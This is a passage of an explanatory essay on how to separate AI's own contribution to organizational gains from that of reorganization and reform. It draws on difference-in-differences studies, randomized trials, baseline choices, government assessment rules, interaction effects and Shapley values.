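# What AI itself adds, and what institutional change could achieve without it

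## What it means to say that AI caused a gain

When an organization adopts artificial intelligence and its results improve, people usually credit the AI. This is a causal claim that the results would have been worse without it. The claim is hard to check because organizations rarely change one thing at a time. A firm that buys an AI tool tends to set new targets, retrain its staff and reassign work in the same months, and some of those changes could have improved results without new technology. The problem now affects a fair part of the economy. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms were using AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

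Institutional change means a change in rules, incentives, management, funding or the organization of work that needs no new technology. Reorganization is institutional change within one organization, such as new teams, workflows or training.

### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The email set merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and merge into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early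 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Management ordered a doubling, supplied AI coding tools without a spending cap, and got the result it wanted. What did the order and the tools each contribute?

The company had no twin that carried on without the order, so the researchers worked with differences inside it. Developers began using the AI tools in different months, and 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never began, as far as the usage logs show. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output after starting with the same person's output before, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. In its stricter form the model is

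log(y_it) = α_i + γ_t + β · Adopted_it + ε_it

where y_it is the number of pull requests that developer i wrote in month t, α_i absorbs whatever is constant about that developer, γ_t absorbs whatever happened to everybody in that month, Adopted_it equals 1 in months when the developer used AI, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β is the effect of using AI, provided that users would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. Output was roughly flat before adoption, which supports that assumption. It cannot rule out that keen developers changed their habits in the very month they picked up the tool.

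When the model includes a further term for accumulated use, output rises by about 12% when a developer starts using AI and grows further as use builds up, reaching 1.46 times the no-AI level at April 2026 usage. In a simpler version of the model, output rose by about 10% after the order, but this rise disappeared once that version accounted for accumulated use.

The order probably worked through adoption, since most developers took up Claude Code, the coding agent that came to dominate at the company, in the wave that followed the email. Everyone received the order on the same day, so there was no comparison group without it, and He et al. do not estimate its separate effect.

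The remaining gap, between 1.46 and 2.09, comes from a rise in early 2026 that lifted users and non-users alike. Better models, automated reviewers, AI tools missing from the logs and pressure to meet the target could all have contributed. He and colleagues put AI's effect somewhere between about 1.5 and 2.09 times, and cannot narrow the range with their data. Even the lower figure depends on the link between accumulated use and output, which may run partly the other way, since productive developers accumulate more AI-written code. Two estimators that don't use earlier adopters as comparisons gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers reply, fairly, that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the direction of the effect is still much better established than its size.

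The company also reorganized its workflow in a way that would have been impossible without the AI. Over the period, the share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

### Four possible outcomes

Statisticians handle such a case by writing down what would have happened under every combination of the two changes. Pashley, Hunter and colleagues (2022) do this in *Causal inference from treatment-control studies having an additional factor* for pairs of treatments where the experimenter controls only one. In their example, a trial randomly assigns patients to one of two ways of opening the abdomen for a Caesarean section, but the way of closing the uterus is chosen for each patient at the time of surgery. Each patient then has four potential outcomes, only one of which occurs.

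Let Y(a, r) be an organization's outcome, such as pull requests per month. Here a is 1 if the organization uses AI and 0 if not, and r is 1 if it carries out the reform and 0 if not.

| | No reform (r = 0) | Reform (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI (a = 0)** | Y(0,0): the old organization with its old tools. At the software company, roughly the 21.2 pull requests of early 2025 | Y(0,1): the reform alone. At the software company, an order to double output with no AI to help; never observed |
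| **AI (a = 1)** | Y(1,0): AI added to an unchanged organization. At the software company, AI tools without the order; visible only among a few early users | Y(1,1): both together. At the software company, the 44.3 pull requests of April 2026 |

Somebody who compares the company before and after sees only the top left and bottom right cells. The difference between them splits into two parts:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

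The first bracket is what AI adds to an organization that has already reformed, and the second is what the reform achieves alone. Both contain Y(0,1), which nobody observed, so the two observed numbers are compatible with any split of the total. Splitting the total using Y(1,0) instead would generally give a different answer if AI and reform are complements or substitutes, meaning that together they yield more or less than the sum of what each yields alone. All this assumes that nothing else changed between the two dates, which is a strong assumption over a year.

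The left-hand side of the equation is the gross benefit, which is the total improvement with AI in use compared with the situation before it. The net contribution of AI is the gross benefit minus the improvement expected without AI. If the reform would have gone ahead anyway, the net contribution is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1). If there would have been no reform without AI, the net contribution equals the gross benefit. The net contribution therefore depends heavily on whether the reform was feasible without AI.

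At the software company, the gross benefit was about 23 pull requests per developer per month. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, developers would have written about 30 a month without it in April 2026, rather than 44.3, and AI's net contribution was about 14 of the 23. If AI caused the whole rise, its net contribution was all 23. This arithmetic is rough, since the 1.46 comes from a model of logarithms and the 44.3 is a plain average, but it indicates how much the unobserved cell matters.

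Government evaluators make a similar distinction. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the British government's handbook on evaluation, describes an impact evaluation as a test of what changed, by how much, and how far the change can be attributed to the intervention. In a summary of the handbook's latest revision, HM Treasury (2026) distinguishes this from benefits management, the project-delivery work of defining, measuring and realising a project's intended benefits. A department can do that work well and still not know how much of the benefit would have occurred without the project.

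A second company shows how much a rule can matter when the tool stays the same. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a large Chinese maker of medical devices that gave about 5,000 employees an internal AI assistant in March 2025. In the first month only 14.8% of them tried it. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with fines for repeated failure. Many people used the assistant for the first time, and many plainly used it to fill the quota. Twelve percent of users submitted exactly 200 queries, and 31% of all queries were repeats or unrelated to work. In July headquarters cut the requirement to 100. Some branches treated the memo announcing the cut as binding and others as a suggestion, so 19 branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 still enforced the old quota in December.

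That muddle allowed Gong and colleagues to compare branches under the two rules in the same month. The lower quota reduced queries by about 30%, and about 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Among the 500 or so sales staff whose results the researchers could see, monthly sales rose by 7%. Branches did not switch at random, so the estimate is reliable only if they were on similar paths beforehand, and sales trends before the switch do look flat. In the notation above, this comparison runs along the bottom row, where a stays at 1 and only the rule changes. An outsider who saw sales rise at a firm with a new AI assistant would very likely have credited the assistant rather than the lower quota.

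The table does not fully apply to this case. A quota of AI queries has no meaning in a firm without AI, so the cell Y(0,1) does not exist for this reform.

### Trials, effect sizes and productivity

The cleanest way to fill in a missing cell is a randomized trial, in which the experimenter decides by lot who gets the treatment. With enough participants, the two groups differ, on average, only in the treatment, so the difference in their results estimates its effect. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports three such trials, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to the 2022–23 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as the developer typed and was far weaker than the coding agents of 2026. Across the three trials, developers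 who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

At Microsoft, the developers who got access to Copilot received an email about it and no instructions about their workload, so that trial comes close to measuring Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), the effect of AI on an organization that otherwise stays the same. At Accenture, the developers who got access also received a training session, and their managers had instructions to encourage use, so the treatment included some reorganization.

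Chance assignment of the AI does not settle the matter if reform varies in the background. Pashley and colleagues work out what such a trial estimates when a fraction π of the participants have the second treatment, independently of the first:

π · [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + (1 − π) · [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

Suppose AI raises output by 40 units in reformed teams and by 10 in unreformed ones, and a fifth of the teams have reformed. The trial will find an average effect of 16 units, which doesn't match the effect in either kind of team, so a company that plans to reform all its teams would be wrong to rely on it. If managers reorganize because their team got the AI, reform is also no longer independent of which teams got it, and the trial measures the combined effect of AI and reorganization.

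Trials of AI in software have become harder to run because developers no longer want to be in the group without it. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, pays experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they plan to do, then randomly decides for each task whether they may use AI. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. In a second round that began in August 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI among returning developers and 4% less among new recruits, though neither result rules out no effect. METR considers these later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The top row of the table is therefore becoming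 hard to observe, at least for programmers.

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, so that they can compare outcomes in different units. The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average, and the effect size is

(average with treatment − average without) / standard deviation

Before the Microsoft trial, developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49. A 26% rise would be 0.22 pull requests, or 0.15 standard deviations. At Accenture the average was 0.13 and the standard deviation 0.47, so the same 26% rise would be only 0.07 standard deviations. A percentage and an effect size can therefore give different impressions of the same gain. For outcomes with a bell-shaped spread, such as most test scores, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile.

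The OECD defines productivity as the volume of output divided by the volume of inputs. The most common version, labour productivity, divides output by labour alone, but it also depends heavily on other inputs, on technical efficiency and on organisational change (OECD, 2018). A better machine and a better manager can therefore produce the same rise in output per worker.

The measured gain also depends on what counts as output. At the software company, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues had no measure of what the added code was worth. A count of pull requests also leaves out the load on each reviewer, which doubled, and spending on Claude Code, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April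 2026. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers through to software releases. They estimate that three generations of AI tools together raised commits, the small recorded steps in which developers save their work, by 180%, but releases by only 30%. The number of new apps in four large app stores rose, but total use of new apps did not.

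### Four views

Many managers think organizational problems limit what their companies gain from AI. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, an article for the news site Axios, that staff report getting more done but the company as a whole sees little result. Some thought entire workflows might need a redesign. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, express the idea as a formula that multiplies AI's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1 for how well a firm's hierarchy and incentives suit the tool. They offer the formula as an argument and do not estimate the factor. Because the factor multiplies only AI's contribution, the formula cannot show what improving the hierarchy and incentives would have achieved without AI.

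Four views need to be tested against the evidence. The first is that the gains are mostly institutional, so the same reforms without AI would have produced most of them and Y(0,1) is close to Y(1,1). The second is that no reorganization of the same people and tools would have come close to the result without AI. The third is that the two contributions cannot be separated, either because the gain arises only from the combination or because the reform has no version without AI, as with the query quota and the automated code review. The fourth is that AI causes the reform, because managers could have reorganized years earlier but did so only when the arrival of AI gave them the reason, the money or the nerve.

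## Which world without AI to compare with

An organization without AI might carry on as before, hire more people, or reform itself well or badly, and AI's net contribution is different in each case. A baseline is the situation without AI that someone compares a result with. Two people can agree about everything the AI did and still disagree about its contribution if one compares the result with last year and the other with a reform that nobody has tried.

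### One office, five baselines

A hypothetical office receives 1,000 benefit claims a week and decides 920 of them. Its backlog of 10,000 claims would grow to 14,000 over a working year of 50 weeks. The office has money for one project this year. If it buys an AI system that reads the documents and drafts the decisions, its staff will decide 1,080 claims a week, and the backlog will fall to 6,000.

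| Baseline | The office without AI | Decisions per week | Backlog | AI's net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The past** | The office on the day before the AI arrived | – | 10,000 | 4,000 fewer claims waiting |
| **The current trend continued** | The same staff and rules for another year | 920 | 14,000 | 8,000 fewer |
| **The usual alternative** | Overtime and temporary staff, as in most such offices | 1,020 | 9,000 | 3,000 fewer |
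| **The best feasible reform** | Clerks check that claims are complete on arrival and send simple ones down a fast lane | 1,060 | 7,000 | 1,000 fewer |
| **Ideal reform** | Every claim arrives complete, the law is simpler and all staff cooperate from the first day | 1,160 | 2,000 | 4,000 more |

The AI does the same work in every row, but its net contribution ranges from 8,000 more claims cleared to 4,000 fewer than an ideal reform would have cleared.

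The past is the easiest baseline to find because the office already has the figures, but it doesn't show how the backlog would have changed over the year without AI. Measured against the past, the AI's gross benefit is a reduction of 4,000 claims. The backlog would otherwise have grown by 4,000, so the AI's net contribution against the trend is 8,000. Comparing with the past can also overstate the AI's contribution. If clerks hired last year would have cut the backlog to 7,000 without AI, only 1,000 of the 4,000 would be the AI's doing.

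Cost-benefit analysts avoid this mistake by following the with-and-without rule. They compare the world with a project to the world without it, rather than the time before the project to the time after. Under Circular A-4, the US government's 2003 guidance on analysing regulations, agencies start from their best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action. The rule excludes the past as a baseline, but any of the other four could still be used, because the rule doesn't specify what the office would otherwise do about its backlog. Economic historians face the same choice when they value an old technology against the next best way of doing its job.

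A medical trial can compare a new drug with a placebo, which shows whether the drug works at all. It can also compare the drug with the best available alternative, called an active comparator. A doctor who already has a good drug to prescribe needs to know whether the new one is better. In ALLHAT, a North American trial published in 2002, 33,357 people with high blood pressure received either one of two newer drugs or chlorthalidone, an old and cheap diuretic. All three lower blood pressure, but the newer drugs prevented no more heart attacks than the diuretic.

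In the claims office, a trial comparing AI with teams that change nothing would resemble a placebo trial. A trial comparing AI with teams that have a fast lane for simple claims would have an active comparator. Cui and colleagues' Copilot trials had no active comparator, since the developers without Copilot worked as before. A trial with an active comparator can still be unfair, because researchers can choose one that is bound to do worse, such as a rival drug at too low a dose or a reform with no budget.

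### Demsetz's objection and a reply

The economist Harold Demsetz objected to judging real institutions against an ideal in a 1969 article, *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint*. He was answering Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that free markets invest too little in invention, partly because inventors cannot insure themselves against failure or charge everyone who benefits from their ideas. Arrow concluded that government, or another body not run for profit, should finance more research. Demsetz replied that Arrow had compared the market with a perfect allocation of resources and then recommended government funding without examining how real governments perform. He called this the "nirvana" approach and wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another.

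Demsetz found three errors in comparing the present arrangement with an ideal. The first is to assume that the grass is always greener, meaning that some other arrangement must do better if the present one falls short of the ideal. The second is to expect a free lunch by ignoring the resources a remedy would need. The third is to suppose that people could be different. Critics then count people's dislike of risk, or their taking less care once insured, as a market failure, although any other arrangement would have to cope with the same people.

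The ideal reform of the claims office involves all three mistakes. It is assumed to cost nothing, it depends on claimants who never forget a document, and the only evidence for it is that the office does badly now. The AI's shortfall of 4,000 claims against this ideal is therefore no reason not to buy it. The same objection applies to the AI, because a supplier's demonstration on clean documents is also an ideal. A fair comparison would use the AI as it would run in this office, including its errors and the resulting appeals.

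A status quo baseline has the opposite fault and makes anything new look too good. A neglected office can improve in many ways, so almost any project that brings money and attention will beat doing nothing. The AI leaves the backlog 8,000 claims below the trend, but the completeness check and the fast lane could have achieved 7,000 of that. Worse management also makes the AI look better. If the office had been deciding only 880 claims a week, the backlog would have been heading for 16,000, and the same AI with the same output would get credit for a reduction of 10,000.

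This reply does not refute Demsetz, who asked for a comparison between real alternatives, not a defence of existing arrangements. Both arguments support using the best feasible reform as the baseline when deciding what to do. Neither resolves the harder disagreement about which reforms are feasible.

### The probability of reform

Feasibility is a matter of degree, so it makes sense to weight a reform's gain by the probability that the reform happens, and then subtract its cost:

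V = p · G − C

Here V is the value of the reform as judged in advance, p is the probability that the reform goes ahead and works, G is its gain over the current trend, and C is the cost of attempting it.

Suppose each claim removed from the backlog is worth $200. The reform would save 7,000 claims, so G is $1.4 million, and C is $300,000 of staff time, which the office spends whether or not the reform succeeds. The AI would save 8,000 claims, worth $1.6 million, and cost $900,000, for a net value of $700,000. If the reform were certain to succeed, it would be worth $1.1 million, which is $400,000 more than the AI. But suppose there is only a 40% chance that the ministry approves it and an 80% chance that it works once approved. Then p is 0.32, the reform's expected value is $148,000, and the AI is worth $552,000 more.

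With these costs, the AI is the better choice whenever p is below about 71%. That assumes the AI is certain to work, which few software buyers would expect. If the AI has a 70% chance of working and achieves nothing if it fails, its expected value falls to $220,000, and the reform is the better choice at any p above 37%. Anyone who accounts for the risk of failure in the reform but not in the AI can find a large net contribution from AI that is due only to that difference in treatment.

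The value of p also depends on who is making the comparison. The manager of the office doesn't control the ministry's approval and has to treat the 40% as a forecast. The minister decides whether to approve, so for the minister only the 80% is a matter of chance. The reform is then worth $820,000, which is more than the AI is worth even if the AI is certain to work. The manager can therefore be right to buy the AI even though the minister is wrong to withhold approval.

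In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discuss a similar case. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he agreed to write the review, he would never finish it. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he ought to decline because he would not finish, while possibilists think he ought to accept because he is able to accept and write the review. A government that buys AI because it knows it will never carry out reform is reasoning like an actualist. It may get the better of the two likely results, but it still cannot say that reform was unavailable or present its own reluctance as a benefit of AI.

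Many real cases lie between the manager and the minister. No single member of a parliament can pass a law, and a minister may expect a union to strike or a successor to reverse the reform, so p can reasonably include other people's likely choices. Setting p too optimistically also does harm, since some technologies have worked where reform had stalled for years. Buying the AI may also change p, by relieving the pressure for reform or giving managers an opportunity for it.

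An auditor who wants to know what a purchase changed should compare the result with what would really have happened without it, however poor. Someone who is still choosing should compare the purchase with the best thing they could do instead. People arguing about AI's benefits can easily confuse these two comparisons.

### Official rules

Some governments require officials to consider alternatives before they use AI. In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-24-10, a memorandum to federal agencies titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). Agencies had to complete an impact assessment for AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to document its expected benefit. They had to give figures, such as lower costs or shorter waits, or, if they could not measure the benefit, show that AI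 was "better suited to accomplish the relevant task as compared to alternative strategies".

In this test, the comparison with alternatives appears only in the sentence about qualitative analysis, so on a literal reading an agency with good figures did not have to make it. Uses of AI that did not affect rights or safety needed no assessment. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, and OMB replaced the memorandum four months later, on 3 April 2025.

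OMB's replacement is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB kept the impact assessment, the testing before deployment and the duty to stop using AI that does not comply. It added an item on costs and savings, and merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI. But agencies must now assess the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", and OMB has removed the reference to alternative strategies. In the claims office, this would move the baseline from overtime or a fast lane back to the office as it stands. The new wording is stricter in one respect, because the comparison covers measured benefits as well as those an agency can only describe. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration, subject to conditions.

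Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, give two possible explanations for the change without choosing between them. (Sorelle Friedler contributed to the earlier memorandum.) The longer text may have been meant to teach agencies how to assess AI, which was no longer necessary a year later. Or the new administration may have cared less about limiting AI to tasks where it is clearly superior. OMB also changed the comparison in the sentence when shortening it, which makes a change of substance more likely. The change attracted little notice. For example, Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) lists much that survived from M-24-10 but does not mention this change.

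Federal agencies can now use AI for some purposes without comparing it even with existing processes. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, advised that AI that helps to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The agency reasons that an official who independently reviews the evidence and then adopts the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision, and in that case no impact assessment is needed. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets the job without formally making the decision.

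Canada asks the question more directly. Departments that automate administrative decisions must complete a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and publish the results. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments state whether they have considered non-automated processes and, if so, why they preferred automation. They also report their current performance and pick from a list the consequences of not deploying the system. Every item except "other" is a failure, such as late service, high costs or missed targets. A department that could solve its problem by other means would have to write that in under "other". The questionnaire produces a risk score, so a poor answer about alternatives does not stop a project. Friedler and Selbst point out that the only solid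 barrier to deployment is who has to sign off.

In December 2025, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) released its *AI impact assessment tool*. Non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include government departments, must use it for any AI covered by the government's policy on responsible use. Officials briefly outline alternatives without AI, which DTA's *Purpose and expected benefits* says may be "cheaper, safer or more reliable". Under DTA's earlier pilot guidance, which was close to M-24-10, officials were to consider whether AI was a good fit for the task compared with those alternatives. Neither the Canadian nor the Australian question requires an estimate of what the alternative would achieve.

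### Simulating a redesign without AI

One way to get such an estimate is to simulate the alternative. Jalali (2026), in *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management*, proposes a framework in which the designers of a work process decide about AI in stages. They first list the steps where AI might help and mark them on a model of the current process. Next they assess how the current process performs, for example by simulating it, and look for bottlenecks. They then draw up new versions, some with AI and others with only ordinary redesign, such as removing tasks, changing their order or doing them in parallel. The designers simulate all versions under the same assumptions and use those without AI as the baseline, so they can compare AI with both the existing process and one reformed without it.

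Jalali tried the framework in a master's course at Stockholm University, where 24 groups of students redesigned the way a fictitious bank signs up customers. Most groups initially expected AI to save a great deal of time. Several estimated that an AI agent that reads applications from emails would halve the total time per case. When they simulated the existing process, they found that the delay was in a fraud check, where two investigators were working near full capacity, so faster intake would only bring cases to that queue sooner.

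The students kept the AI email agent but lowered it from high to medium priority, and made it conditional on moving the fraud check earlier and giving that check its own AI agent. The course is weak evidence that the framework leads to better decisions, because it had no comparison group and Jalali both designed and taught it. Jalali does not report how the versions without AI performed, so the AI's net contribution is unknown even for the fictitious bank. Such a simulation can estimate G, the gain from a redesign that everybody follows, but the designers still have to estimate p from experience with real organizations.

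## Splitting a gain when AI and reorganization affect each other

Even an organization that knew its results in all four cases, with and without AI and with and without reform, might be unable to say how much of its gain came from AI, because AI can have a different effect after the reform than before it. Statisticians call the difference between those two effects the interaction term:

I = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

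Grouping the terms makes the meaning clearer:

I = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

This is what AI adds after the reform minus what it adds without the reform. It also equals what the reform adds with AI minus what it adds without AI. If I is positive, AI and the reform are complements, and if it is negative, they are substitutes. Substitutes can both be useful, but having one reduces the gain from the other, as with an umbrella and a raincoat. If I is zero, the total gain is the sum of the two separate effects, so there is no dispute about how to split it.

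### The area of a rectangle

According to a well-known story, a journalist asked the psychologist Donald Hebb whether nature or nurture contributes more to personality. Hebb asked in return whether length or width contributes more to the area of a rectangle.

Stretching a rectangle from 2 units wide and 3 high to 4 wide and 5 high increases its area from 6 to 20. Widening it alone would increase the area to 12, a gain of 6, and making it taller alone would increase the area to 10, a gain of 4. The other 4 of the 14 added units lie in a corner that exists only because both sides grew. They are the interaction term, 20 − 12 − 10 + 6 = 4. Widening adds 6 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second.

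The size of the corner depends on the unit of measurement. Doubling the width doubles the area whatever the height, so in percentage terms the two changes do not interact. Suppose that at the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output, AI multiplied output by 1.46 and everything else multiplied it by 1.43. About 4 of the 23 extra pull requests per developer per month would belong to the corner, but on a logarithmic scale there would be no interaction. A claim that AI and reform are complements therefore needs to specify the unit.

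In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained when it makes sense to divide an effect among its causes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, counting the bricks each man laid fairly measures his contribution. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense as a measure of what each contributed. Lewontin concluded that causes of a single event have separate shares only if they act independently.

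The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed this problem in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). When gravity and an electrical force act on a particle together, physicists can say how much each contributes to its acceleration, because each force would produce a definite acceleration by itself and the accelerations add. A plant's height can't be divided between its genes and its soil in this way, because genes without any environment would produce no plant. AI and reorganization can resemble either case. The gains from an AI that answers customers' emails and a new rota for the telephone staff may add up, as the forces do. The automated code review at the software company is closer to the plant.

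Geneticists often avoid the problem by estimating how much of the variation in a population, such as differences in height between plants, is associated with differences in genes. Lewontin objected that this estimate depends on which genes and environments are common in that population, so it does not show what changing either would do. Likewise, if hardly any firm in an industry had reorganized, nearly all the explained differences between firms might be associated with their use of AI, even if reorganization would have helped them more. Lewontin wanted researchers to study the results for every combination of causes, which for two yes-or-no causes means the table of four cells.

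### Practices that work only together

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the standard theory of complements inside firms in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990). They wanted to explain why manufacturers that bought flexible, programmable machines were also making shorter production runs, updating their products more often, holding less stock and filling orders faster. In their model, each of these practices makes the others more profitable. For two yes-or-no practices, this means that I is not negative. With more practices, the condition must hold for every pair, whatever the firm does about the rest. Milgrom and Roberts proved that when one element, such as computing, becomes cheaper, the most profitable response is to move the whole group of practices in the same direction.

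Under these conditions, changing one practice alone can fail. Suppose an insurer buys an AI that drafts letters to customers. Supervisors still approve every letter, and they now have more text to read, so profit falls by 10. If the insurer instead lets clerks send letters without approval and without the AI, they make more mistakes and profit falls by 5. If it does both, profit rises by 20. The interaction is 20 + 10 + 5 = 35. A manager who tries the changes one at a time will reject both, and so will two managers who each control only one of them.

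Milgrom and Roberts gave a real example in a later article, *Complementarities and Fit* (1995). During the 1980s General Motors spent about $80 billion on robots and other equipment without seriously changing its personnel policies, decision-making or product development. By the early 1990s it had assembly lines that should have been among the most flexible in the world but made only a single model. General Motors had other problems too, so the case illustrates the theory but is weaker as a test of it.

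The theory explains what follows if practices are complements, but finding out which ones are takes measurement, and economists have looked for evidence in the records of many firms. Without measurement, people can use the theory to excuse any failure. When an AI project disappoints, its supplier can always blame a missing reorganization, even if the project was simply bad. Executives who think that AI will pay off once they redesign their workflows are assuming that I is large and positive.

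### Pairs and AI at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (*Organization Science*, 2026), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues report an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in which they observed all four cells. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals from research and development (R&D) and the commercial side each spent a day on a real product problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair consisted of an R&D specialist and a commercial specialist working together over a video link. The AI was a tool built on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July workshop.

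Pairing people from two departments needs no new technology, so it counts as reorganization. The groups produced 550 solutions, and human experts rated each from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from. The table shows how far each group's average quality was above that of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations. The differences in the last row and column are calculated from the published averages.

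| | Alone | In a pair | Added by pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 0 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| **With AI** | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.019 |
| **Added by AI** | 0.373 | 0.147 | **−0.226** |

AI raised average quality by 0.373 standard deviations for people working alone but by only 0.147 for pairs, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.242). The interaction is −0.226, so AI and pairing look like substitutes on this measure.

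A likely reason is that AI supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have brought. Without AI, R&D specialists working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial specialists commercial ones, but with AI this difference disappeared. The pattern across jobs also fits this explanation. Among people who seldom worked on new products, pairing without AI added almost nothing (0.023), so AI had little to replace, and it helped pairs about as much as individuals. Among people whose jobs included product development, pairing added 0.309 without AI, and AI then added only 0.088 to pairs. These subgroups are small, and the difference between them in how AI and pairing interact could easily be due to chance.

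The overall interaction is also uncertain. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.17 for the interaction and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.55 to +0.10. The data are therefore compatible with strong substitution, simple addition or even mild complementarity. Interactions are hard to measure because the errors of all four averages add up. Measuring this one as precisely as the average effect of AI would have taken about four times as many professionals, or more than 3,000.

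Pairs with AI had the highest average of the four groups, but that isn't evidence that the effects of AI and human collaboration are additive. If the effects had added up, pairs with AI would have scored 0.618 rather than 0.392, though additivity remains possible given the margin of error. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites an earlier version of the experiment as a sign that the two can be additive.

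Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that roughly 40% of AI's benefit to individuals came from improving work that is not collaborative, and 60% from replacing what a teammate would do. They base this on AI having helped pairs 40% as much as it helped individuals, and they call the split indicative. The 60% is the interaction divided by AI's effect on individuals, so it is no more certain than the interaction. The split also covers only AI's effect on people working alone, not the joint gain of 0.392 from AI and pairing together.

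The very best solutions show a different pattern. Among people working alone without AI, 5.8% of solutions ranked in the top tenth of all submissions. Pairing people without AI raised that share by 3.7 percentage points, giving AI to individuals raised it by 1.9, and doing both raised it by 9.2. The interaction is therefore +3.6 points, which would make AI and pairing complements, but its standard error is about 5 points, so it could be chance. A company that develops only its few best ideas would care more about this outcome than about the average, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that Procter & Gamble did.

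Some features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary work. The pairs were mostly strangers who worked together for one day. People in the AI groups had an hour of training with the tool, so AI's measured effect includes the effect of that training. Solutions written with AI were more than twice as long as the others, and the experts may have guessed which ones they were, although length did not predict quality among the solutions written without AI. The comparison also leaves out labour costs, even though a pair uses two people's time to produce one solution.

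### The Shapley value

If such a company credited each change with the gain it achieves alone, AI would get 0.373 and the personnel change 0.245, which add up to 158% of the joint gain. If it credited each change only with what it adds to the other, AI would get 0.147 and the personnel change 0.019, which add up to 42%. Another rule is needed to get shares that add up to 100%.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed one in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), as a way to divide the winnings of a group of players. It credits each player, or here each cause, with its added effect, averaged over every order in which the causes could arrive:

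φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_R [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here φ_i is the share of cause i, and n is the number of causes, which can arrive in n! orders. R is one of those orders, P is the set of causes that come before i in R, and v is the result when only the causes in brackets are present. Shapley proved that this is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable causes get equal shares, a cause that never changes the result gets nothing, and a cause's share in two problems added together is the sum of its shares in each.

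With two causes there are only two orders, and AI's share becomes

φ_AI = ½ [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + ½ [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)]

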